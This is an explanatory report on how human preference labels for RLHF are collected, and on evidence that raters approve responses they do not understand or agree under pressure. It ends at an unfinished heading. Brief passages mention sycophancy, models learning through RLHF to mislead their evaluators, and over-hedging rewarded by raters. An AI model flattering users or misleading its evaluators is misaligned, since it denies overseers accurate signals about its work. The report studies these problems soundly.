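# Human preference labels from raters who do not understand what they judge or feel pressed to agree

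## How preference labels are collected and what an approval is taken to mean

A preference label records that a person chose one of a language model's responses to a prompt over another. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train models to give the kinds of answers people chose, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some labels come from people using chatbots, but many come from raters, who are usually paid to judge what models write.

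*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), explains that much of the technique's appeal is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is usually true, but some raters approve answers they do not understand, and some approve because the situation makes agreeing easier than objecting. It is easy to confuse both with raters who understand the answers but disagree because they want different things from them. Better training might help raters who cannot tell which answer is good, but it does not help those who can tell and still approve a bad one under pressure, and a difference in values may not need fixing.

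### From one comparison to a trained model

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The model produces a confident but incorrect response: "Yes. Ibuprofen is a safe everyday painkiller and does not interact with warfarin at normal doses." It also produces a hedged response, which is correct: "Probably best not. The combination can raise your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is often a better choice, though regular use may affect warfarin too, so check with your pharmacist."

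A rater sees two responses to the same prompt side by side and picks one, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic dropped the comparisons marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary choices, so a mild preference counted as much as a certain one. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a faster method in which raters ranked four to nine responses at once and the team split each ranking into all its possible pairs. One rater's ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. With both methods, each comparison enters training as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

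The developers then train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single score. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. After that comes the policy, the language model that people will actually talk to. It generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. (Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.)

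No rater takes part in that last stage. The InstructGPT team ran it on about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, using a reward model trained on human rankings for about 33,000 others. If a rater picked the confident answer about warfarin, that choice may also affect answers on other subjects, because the reward model extrapolates from that comparison, and thousands more, to prompts that nobody rated.

Lambert points out that a response labeled "chosen" is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong.

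### Who does the choosing

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors passed a screening test, went through onboarding, worked from long written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Their rating screen had a Skip button and showed the total time they had spent. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations.

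The researchers generally told raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, though the InstructGPT paper adds that some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Screening covered candidates' agreement with the researchers on sensitive content and on rankings, a writing sample, and the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. It did not test subject knowledge such as pharmacology. An unqualified rater would therefore skip the warfarin question only if they felt out of their depth, and a fluent wrong answer gives them little reason to feel that way.

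Anthropic's arrangement was looser. Its crowdworkers came mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs paid by the task, and partly from Upwork, where the company could pay by the hour. Per-task pay discourages slow work, since workers who take longer on each task earn less. The team found that Mechanical Turk workers produced data much more rapidly, but that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality work. It let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. It checked samples of their writing rather than their labels, because it guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. According to Anthropic's 2022 paper, the researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

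Developers now typically buy human labels from vendors, whose work follows detailed written instructions covering corner cases and priorities. Lambert describes a small contract as worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality.

Some projects recruit raters for competence instead. *StoryAlign* (2026), which concerns judging fiction, hired English majors on formal contracts and told them to read every candidate story before scoring any. Someone reviewed a random sample of the ratings after every 50 groups of stories. For the warfarin question, the equivalent would be a panel of pharmacists, whose judgements would presumably each cost much more.

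Product users also provide labels, by clicking a thumb up or down or picking between two responses the application shows them. They are unpaid and receive no instructions. Their one advantage over paid raters is that they know what they wanted. But the woman with the headache asked because she did not know the answer. If she clicks on the confident response, her click reflects relief as much as a judgment of the answer. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses. The worry is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users when it should correct them.

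### What developers assume when they use a label

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that preference labelling rests on three assumptions: the rater has a preference about the responses, the task captures that preference, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. In their view, these are plausibly fine when one response is clearly better and raters share an understanding of what they are judging. The assumptions weaken as questions become more unfamiliar, ambiguous or value-laden, and some of the raters' answers then reflect no opinion at all (survey researchers call these non-attitudes).

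Often, each comparison has very few labels to aggregate. For cost reasons, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Any averaging therefore has to happen inside the reward model, across similar comparisons. A rater's mistake about warfarin can average out only if other raters judge similar questions correctly or make the opposite mistake.

Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts, including what a community finds acceptable. Or they may share authority over how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the public. Developers who check raters' labels against the developers' own answers are treating raters as extensions of their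 judgement. Measuring agreement between raters makes sense for the first two roles, but little sense for a representative panel, because the panel's purpose may be to show where people disagree.

Approval without comprehension fails under extension because the designers would not have picked the confident answer. It fails under evidence because someone who knows nothing about drug interactions supplies no evidence about them. Under authority, on Coyne's account, a judgement counts because of who gives it, so an uninformed choice is not automatically void, much as an uninformed vote still counts. That might do for questions of tone or of what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, but it is hard to see how it could settle whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Pressure seems to spoil a label in all three roles, since the choice is then partly somebody else's. Coyne recommends splitting annotation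 into separate dimensions and matching each to the role that suits it. In this example, that would mean asking about accuracy and manner separately, and perhaps asking different people.

### Four raters, one record

Suppose the record lists the hedged answer as chosen. A developer would want this label, but four different kinds of rater could have produced it.

A pharmacist who picks the hedged answer because they know about the warfarin interaction it mentions has an informed preference. A second rater knows nothing about the interaction, has no leaning either way, and guesses to get to the next item. A third also knows nothing about warfarin but picks the hedged answer because they find caution reassuring or remember reading in the instructions that humility is good. This is approval without comprehension. The rater may be sincere and feel quite sure, but they would have picked the hedged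 answer just as readily if it had been wrong. A fourth rater gives approval under pressure. They think the confident answer is better but pick the hedged one because the screen already shows it as the suggested label and a reviewer has sent back their last few disagreements.

The record could instead show that the confident, wrong answer won. A rater who guesses will choose it about half the time. A rater who approves without understanding can easily choose it, because a plain "yes" looks like knowledge to someone who cannot check the content. A rater who knows better may choose it under pressure, for instance when the user has written that her doctor already said ibuprofen was fine and the rater does not like to side against the doctor. An informed rater may even prefer it if the task asked which response was clearer rather than which was right. A label in favour of the wrong answer is therefore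 weak evidence that the rater was ignorant.

Showing raters the same pair again a week later would separate some of these cases. A rater who is guessing will switch about half the time, but one who trusts a confident tone will choose the same way again and so pass a consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own consistency checks, which can miss a rater who steadily judges by a different criterion from the one intended.

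### Error, values, and which way the errors lean

Whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin is a question of fact, not values, and a rater who gets it wrong has made an error. Two pharmacists could still disagree about the hedged answer without either being mistaken. One might find "probably best not" too soft for a real danger, while the other might think a blunter warning would frighten the patient.

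Differences of that second sort are large and well documented. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose among responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. When a chatbot user writes about struggling with a loss, for example, one person would want the model to speak of faith and another would want it to say that healing takes time. A developer who treats the minority choice in such a case as a mistake discards real preferences.

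Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. These raters may have the same values and differ only in how they read the word, in which case the remedy is to rewrite the question.

When labels are wrong, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Random label noise is equally likely to favour either response, whatever the responses contain. Directional label bias favours some feature of a response, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. Suppose a hundred raters judge the warfarin pair and only thirty know the facts. If the other seventy guess at random, about half of them choose the hedged answer, which is correct, and it wins by roughly 65 to 35. If the seventy go by confidence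 of tone, the hedged answer loses by 30 to 70. Adding a thousand raters in the same proportions would make either result firmer, including the wrong one. Approval without comprehension tends to be directional, because raters who cannot judge the substance rely on visible features instead, and pressure nearly always favours a particular answer.

Raters can also lean towards hedging rather than confidence. The InstructGPT team noticed that its model hedged too much, sometimes responding that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one. The team suspected, but did not test, that raters had rewarded hedging because they were told to reward humility, and that the reward model had learned this preference. Raters who chose the hedged warfarin answer for its cautious tone would have contributed to this problem even though their label was correct.

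Lambert, however, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI-generated labels are low in noise and high in bias. This may well be right as a comparison between the two sources, but Lambert warns in the same book that human labels are still biased towards long answers, certain openings and flattery, and that these biases pass easily into the trained model.

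### What human labels still do in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human preference labels for this kind of training. When software can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass its tests, they reward the model for being correct without using a rater. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an openly released model, describes automatically checked rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, with RLHF as a separate later stage for instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". For a sister model, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA built pairs of accepted and rejected examples from images by testing whether the outcome was correct, so the pairs have the same form as preference labels but don't record anyone's preference.

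AI judges have taken over another part of the work, largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, collected no new human labels and took every reward from an existing open reward model. It used the prompts from HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, but did not train on that dataset's human labels. The judgements that shaped the borrowed reward model still affected the training, including any that its original raters gave without understanding.

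Developers still collect new human labels for qualities that no program can check. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on a mixture that included votes by visitors to Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Its October 2026 report on *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* described an "alignment teacher", a model trained mainly by RLHF to match human preferences in conversation, partly on newly collected preference data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training data for its Claude 4 models included material from labelling services, paid contractors and consenting users. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by the website ConductAtlas, says that workers hired through outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The warfarin question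 is open-ended and a good answer depends partly on tone, so no test suite will flag the bad one.

Researchers also use human labels to check AI judges. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three raters judged whether a fact about a user was relevant to a prompt, for 3,973 pairs of facts and prompts. On average they marked about 20 per cent as relevant, while the AI judges marked between 40 and 60 per cent. Three raters make a small panel, but without their labels the gap would not have been found. The reliability of such a check depends on how well the raters understand what they are judging.

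Outsiders can seldom check whether raters understood what they judged. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no information in Google's Gemini reports on how the company trained or screened its raters, how many preference labels it collected or whether it filtered them. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

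## Experiments on raters who do not understand what they judge

Experiments can reveal more than preference labels about what raters understood, because the researcher controls what raters see. Experimenters can plant an error in a response, or swap one response for another, and check whether anyone notices. The best-known swapping experiment used photographs of faces.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had just rejected instead.

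Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. The others looked at the wrong face and explained why they had preferred it. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they were now holding, and others fitted only the original. For example, someone looking at a solemn face said they had chosen her because she smiled. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as the genuine ones. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

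People may have noticed but thought it rude to say so, in which case the experiment measured pressure rather than blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews afterwards suggested people really had failed to notice. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since someone too polite to object during the task might stay polite in the interview.

The effect found with faces also occurs with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. In Hall and colleagues' *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half of them even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

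These experiments cast doubt on the idea that people who can explain a choice must remember making it. They don't test comprehension, because people can't be wrong about which jam they like.

### The same trick on a labelling screen

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the same method to preference labelling. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and asked each to pick the better chatbot response in 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

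On half the trials, participants then saw a second page with a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice in writing. On four of those ten trials, it was the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or whether this one had been A or B, so participants had to rely on memory. In the warfarin example, a rater who had just picked "Probably best not" would see "Yes. Ibuprofen is a safe everyday painkiller" and a box for explaining what made it better.

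Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected at all. Wu sorted the other 182 justifications into three kinds:

- In 69 cases (34.5 per cent of all swaps), the justification described the response the participant had really chosen. One person wrote that "it went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of their original choice but not of the text on the screen. Wu calls this kind Recall.
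- In 42 cases (21 per cent), the justification described the swapped response. Wu calls this kind Accepted.
- In 71 cases (35.5 per cent), it was too vague to match to either response, as with "Good response. I like it". Wu calls this kind Generic.

In one of the Accepted cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participant chose a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". A lapse of memory does not fully explain this case, because the participant had read the false claim closely enough to repeat part of it and still thought it accurate.

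### What the 91 per cent means

Wu reports that 91 per cent of swaps went undetected, but counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the response they had chosen. Anyone who noticed a swap but assumed the website had a fault and carried on was counted as not noticing. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though some of them may have worked it out only when they thought back. These nine and the 11 who objected at least once are the 40 per cent of participants in whom Wu found some awareness.

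In the Recall cases, about a third of the swaps, participants gave reasons that fit their original choice, whether or not they had noticed that the text had changed. The 42 Accepted cases are the clearest evidence that people adopted a choice they had not made, so 21 per cent is a better estimate of confirmed choice blindness than 91 per cent, though the cases with vague justifications could include more.

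Language models coded the justifications. Two models judged whether each justification mentioned the swap, and they agreed every time, which is unsurprising for such a simple question. Deciding which of the two responses a justification matches takes more judgement. Four models did that first, and a second round with three more changed 13 classifications. Wu reports that all the first-round classifications were also checked manually, but still says human validation would strengthen the result. Wu's range of 86.2 to 94.2 per cent for undetected swaps is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 trials as independent even though each person contributed four.

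The larger difficulty is applying the experiment to real preference labels. Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen, on a page built for the purpose, and a real labelling system would already have saved the original choice. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and stay silent corrupt the training data just as much as people who don't notice, but that would be true only if the system took its label from the page with the swap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, or give any error rate for them. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels and tried similar swaps on AI judges, but neither experiment used the human participants' labels.

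The experiment does show that a rater's written reason for a choice does not confirm that the rater made that choice. A developer might ask raters to justify their labels as a quality check, assuming that people who can explain a choice must have thought about it. Wu's participants wrote justifications for choices they had not made, and these matched the genuine ones in length and timing. If a software fault had reversed some of the labels, the participants' explanations would mostly not have revealed it.

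In the same study, participants' real choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters about 63 per cent of the time. Low agreement could mean that people did not understand the responses, wanted different things from them or saw little difference between two mediocre answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in a computer science course judge responses from the same dataset in two ways. The students scored each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, saw the responses in pairs and picked one or declared a tie. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice 60 per cent of the time. Two different students looking at the same pair made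 the same choice 59 per cent of the time.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format or the other, and only about 12 per cent were reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the format of the question and did not measure comprehension. Still, differences in values between people cannot explain why the same person gives two different answers, so at least some of the disagreement in such datasets must come from weak preferences or from how the question is asked.

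### Confident wording and missed errors

The swapping experiments don't show whether raters would spot a factual error in a response they had every chance to read. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much the response's tone affects whether raters spot such errors. The models they used are now long out of date, but their design separates style from accuracy better than most.

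The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, with hidden instructions that varied the style. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline had no style instruction. One group of Prolific workers checked the responses for seven kinds of error, including factual ones, while separate groups rated overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves, because a change of style might change how many errors a model makes.

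The table gives the share of responses in which each group saw a factual error, leaving out those where the model refused to answer.

| Style of response | Crowd raters | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters underreported errors in every style, and by much more in assertive responses. They reported the most errors in the hedged responses, where the researchers found the fewest. The hedged responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported.

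The researchers' percentages come from only 300 examples across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent amounts to two or three responses and could easily be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive responses is too big to dismiss as chance. A more serious worry is that Hosking and colleagues made the reference judgements themselves while testing their own hypothesis, and they concede that these judgements are not strictly unbiased.

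Hosking and colleagues measured the errors that raters missed but not what the raters knew, so one can't tell from their results whether a rater was unable to judge or didn't check. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence per pair of responses, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically had less than three minutes to read two responses, look for seven kinds of error in each and search the web. One model's recipe for sloe gin described sloes as "prune plums", but a rater who looked them up could have learned in a minute that they are the fruit of the blackthorn.

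Ordinary carelessness does not explain this well. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different prompt, and raters marked them down more than 97 per cent of the time. Raters also judged these responses less factual, even though being off topic does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression of a response and let it influence their judgement of the details. These raters would pass an attention check because they were paying attention, but the check would not show whether they had verified the facts.

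Raters also tended to give higher overall quality scores to answers that were rated more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because confident answers are better on average, but Llama 2, the only model in the set trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Wu cites later work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

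### Experts and non-experts on the same responses

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledge matters in judging emotional support by giving the same responses to people who have relevant knowledge and people who don't. The study used posts in which Reddit users vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 wrote three replies to each post, one in its default manner, one as a friend and one as a therapist.

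They were most interested in endorsement, their term for agreement with the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame. If a user writes that her sister ignored a message out of spite, "That must have hurt" comforts her, but "She was clearly trying to punish you" endorses her explanation, which the model has no way to check.

Two clinically trained raters coded 60 responses for endorsement and other behaviours. Using a simplified version of the same definitions, 94 lay participants judged a set that included those responses, with about three people seeing each one. By majority vote, the lay participants caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, or 60 per cent. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. For comfort, they caught 86 per cent.

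Chi and colleagues asked people to identify something specific in the text, which is closer to measuring comprehension than anything Hosking and colleagues did. But detecting a defined feature is only part of understanding a response. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge, with agreement of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, even though these were presumably the clearer ones.

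The same participants rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although friend-style replies contained more endorsement. A developer therefore cannot tell from a helpfulness rating how much endorsement a reply contains. The similar ratings are not evidence of a mistake, since someone in distress may reasonably want an ally, and the study did not follow users to see whether endorsement harmed them.

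Medical answers should give a cleaner test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave five physicians and ten lay people the same 90 answers to patients' questions, 30 from each of three chatbots. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots, with ChatGPT ahead on accuracy, completeness and urgency, but the lay participants liked all three about equally.

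These results are weak evidence that the lay participants approved of answers they did not understand. The physicians scored medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay participants scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer, so the two groups were answering different questions. The physicians also flagged almost no invented facts, so there were few for the lay participants to miss. The scores for ease of understanding recorded how well the lay participants felt they understood. Afolabi and colleagues did not test whether they were right, and instead inferred a difference in understanding from the difference in ratings.

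*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to questions about abuse carried out through technology. Experts had rated 22 of the responses as perfect. Participants' ratings of how easily they could follow the advice, and how confident they felt about it, did not differ significantly between these and the imperfect responses. This does not show that there was no difference, and advice can be easy to follow and still be flawed. The study did not measure whether participants understood what was wrong with the imperfect responses.

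Partial expertise can also cause problems. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared people's judgements of AI-written research reports with those of an AI judge. Some raters were near-experts in the topic, and others were deep experts, whose knowledge matched it closely. Near-experts agreed with the AI judge on whether an answer was relevant 43.3 per cent of the time, and deep experts agreed 54.7 per cent of the time.

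When they disagreed with the model, both groups kept their own answer about 15 to 17 per cent of the time, but near-experts adopted the model's answer significantly more often, while deep experts tended to treat the difference as subjective. The study varied expertise and did not measure comprehension or, on this question, error. Still, it suggests that people with less knowledge defer more readily, which would make ignorance and pressure hard to separate in practice. If near-experts check an AI judge and then adopt its answers, their agreement is poor evidence that the judge was right.

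Experts also miss errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the four-point errors but only 29 per cent of the two-point errors. These figures measure detection directly because the researchers knew where the errors were. The study had no group of non-experts, so it doesn't show how much expertise helped.

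Experts disagree about the right answer on some material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models classified the same texts. Pairs of experts agreed 93 per cent of the time where the language models agreed with each other, but only 60 per cent of the time where the models were divided. Agreement among the non-experts fell in much the same way. The study measured disagreement, not comprehension or error. Hiring experts will not resolve disagreement that comes from ambiguous texts or classification rules.

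### Time to judge

A rater may know enough to judge a response but lack the time. In the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues gave some people two seconds to look at each pair, some five seconds and some as long as they liked. The number of swaps people noticed did not differ significantly between two seconds and five. People with no limit noticed more, but even when the two faces were quite different, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps as they happened. Most people given two seconds said afterwards that this had been enough. If raters are similar, asking them is a poor way to find out whether they had enough time.

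Having enough time had a clearer benefit in a more demanding task. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that gave some participants enough time and others too little. Those with enough time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance. The experiment directly tested how well people evaluate information, but participants did not choose between two responses.

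Even participants with enough time were not good judges of what to trust. Those without a language model scored 44.3 per cent on trustworthiness, and those who could use one throughout scored 34.0 per cent. The difference is modest and the paper advises caution about it, but it matters for labelling because a rater with time to spare may well use that time to ask a chatbot.

The effect of time is hard to isolate when responses differ in length. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examines how well people detect errors in responses of different lengths, but the longer responses also took longer to read. The researchers say they cannot tell whether differences in performance came from the amount of information, the time spent on it or fatigue. The same problem arises in preference labelling whenever one response is much longer than the other.

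Removing a time limit also helps only if raters use the extra time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) selected questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, then showed participants a model's answer. When the answer came without sources or an explanation, participants agreed with wrong answers 78.2 per cent of the time and with right ones 67.2 per cent. When the model was wrong, they were also more confident and spent less time on the question (0.89 minutes against 1.05).

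The researchers caution that this reversal probably comes from their choice of questions, whose wrong answers happened to look more plausible than the right ones. They measured error but did not test whether participants understood the answers. The warfarin question could well have the same effect, since its wrong answer sounds like common knowledge.

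## Experiments on pressure to agree

A rater who knows that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin may still choose the answer that calls the combination safe if agreeing is easier than objecting.

Some people who go along with others keep their own opinion but say what they think others want to hear, which psychologists call normative influence. Others change their opinion because they treat what others think as evidence, which is called informational influence. This can be sensible, since a rater who learns that three pharmacists chose the hedged answer has learned something about warfarin. Either way, the developer gets a label that isn't an independent judgement, but the remedies differ. Letting raters answer in private should reduce normative influence but not informational influence, while hiding other people's opinions should reduce both.

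Researchers can distinguish raters who feel pressed to agree from raters who do not understand what they judge by comparing public answers with private ones, by asking again once the pressure has gone, or by paying people for correct answers. They also need a group under no pressure, to show whether people can tell good from bad at all, but few experiments include all of these.

Only one of these experiments collected preference labels, and it used routes through a simple computer game instead of chatbot responses. In the others, participants compared phones, matched lines, checked figures in tables or rated chatbots they had just talked to.

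### The person who asks

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, interviewed 250 male auto rickshaw drivers and 200 male students at an elite science institute in Bangalore. An interviewer played a short music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She pointed to one phone, said it "uses my new player", and repeated this just before playing the video on it.

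In the first experiment, the two videos were identical. Of 200 participants, 103 preferred the one on the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 correctly said they looked the same. The preference for the interviewer's video was strongest when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator (35 to 7). With a local interviewer it was 19 to 9, but a difference of that size between interviewers could have been chance.

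In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halving its frame rate. They told some participants nothing about whose players they were, and told the others that the worse video was running on the interviewer's new player. Each row of the table covers 50 people.

| Participants and interviewer | Chose the bad video | Chose the good video | Said they looked the same |
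|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no player mentioned | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no player mentioned | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Most drivers in the groups that heard nothing about a player could see the difference, so poor eyesight or unfamiliarity with phones can't explain why 27 of 50 chose the bad video when it belonged to the foreign interviewer. The translator complicates the comparison between interviewers, because drivers with the foreign interviewer had two people listening instead of one. Dell and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the foreigner's status or the extra listener mattered more.

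It is harder to tell whether the participants were being polite. Dell and colleagues think most of them were sincere because their reasons were so detailed. One student, who had watched the same video twice, said the interviewer's version had "a better frame rate". But participants in Johansson's and Wu's swapping experiments also gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Polite participants could invent such details too, so the details don't show whether someone was sincere. Everyone in Bangalore answered the interviewer face to face, and a comparison group answering on anonymous slips would have helped settle the question.

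Raters who see responses marked only A and B do not know which one the developer would like to win, so this bias should have little effect. It could return if the interface named the newer model or the instructions revealed what the developer hoped to find. Paid raters may also have more to lose than a rickshaw driver who will never see the interviewer again, because a reviewer can reject their work.

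Survey researchers have long known about a related tendency, acquiescence, which is agreeing with a statement whatever it claims. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser reported that a majority of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while a majority of a comparable group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Some people must have been ready to agree with either statement. They may have done so out of politeness, or because agreeing takes less thought than working out an objection.

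Raters choosing between two responses have no statement to agree with, which is one reason to collect preferences as comparisons. Acquiescence is a bigger concern when raters are asked "Is this response accurate?" or are shown a label and asked to confirm it. Developers can check for it by asking some raters whether a response is right and others whether it is wrong. If the share who say yes to the first question differs from the share who say no to the second, some raters are agreeing with the question.

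### Other people's judgements

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one participant among a group of actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On most rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer too in about a third of those rounds, although people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of participants never did so.

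Asch's work roughly separates the two kinds of influence. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out, while others said they had begun to doubt their own judgement. Participants conformed much less when Asch let them write their answers privately, so much of the effect came from having to disagree out loud.

Most raters work alone at a screen, so that part of the finding probably applies only where raters meet to settle disagreements. An experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, *Social Influence Bias* (2013), is closer to ordinary rating work. They used a news site whose users voted comments up or down, and gave a random selection of about 100,000 comments a false vote as soon as they appeared. A false upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and raised final scores by 25 per cent on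 average. False downvotes drew some further downvotes, but other readers offset them with upvotes, and final scores were not significantly lower.

Comments received the false votes at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. Politeness is also an unlikely explanation, since readers had no need to please a stranger who voted. Readers may have taken the vote as evidence that the comment was good, or they may have read the comment more charitably without thinking about the vote, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

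For a developer, the danger of showing raters each other's labels is that their agreement stops meaning very much. Suppose three raters each have a 70 per cent chance of judging the warfarin pair correctly. If they work independently, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, yet the three agree on every item, and a developer who measures agreement would conclude that the data had improved. (Replacing the people with AI judges does not remove the problem, because these also shift towards labels that simulated peers assert, as Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, found.)

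### A label already on the screen

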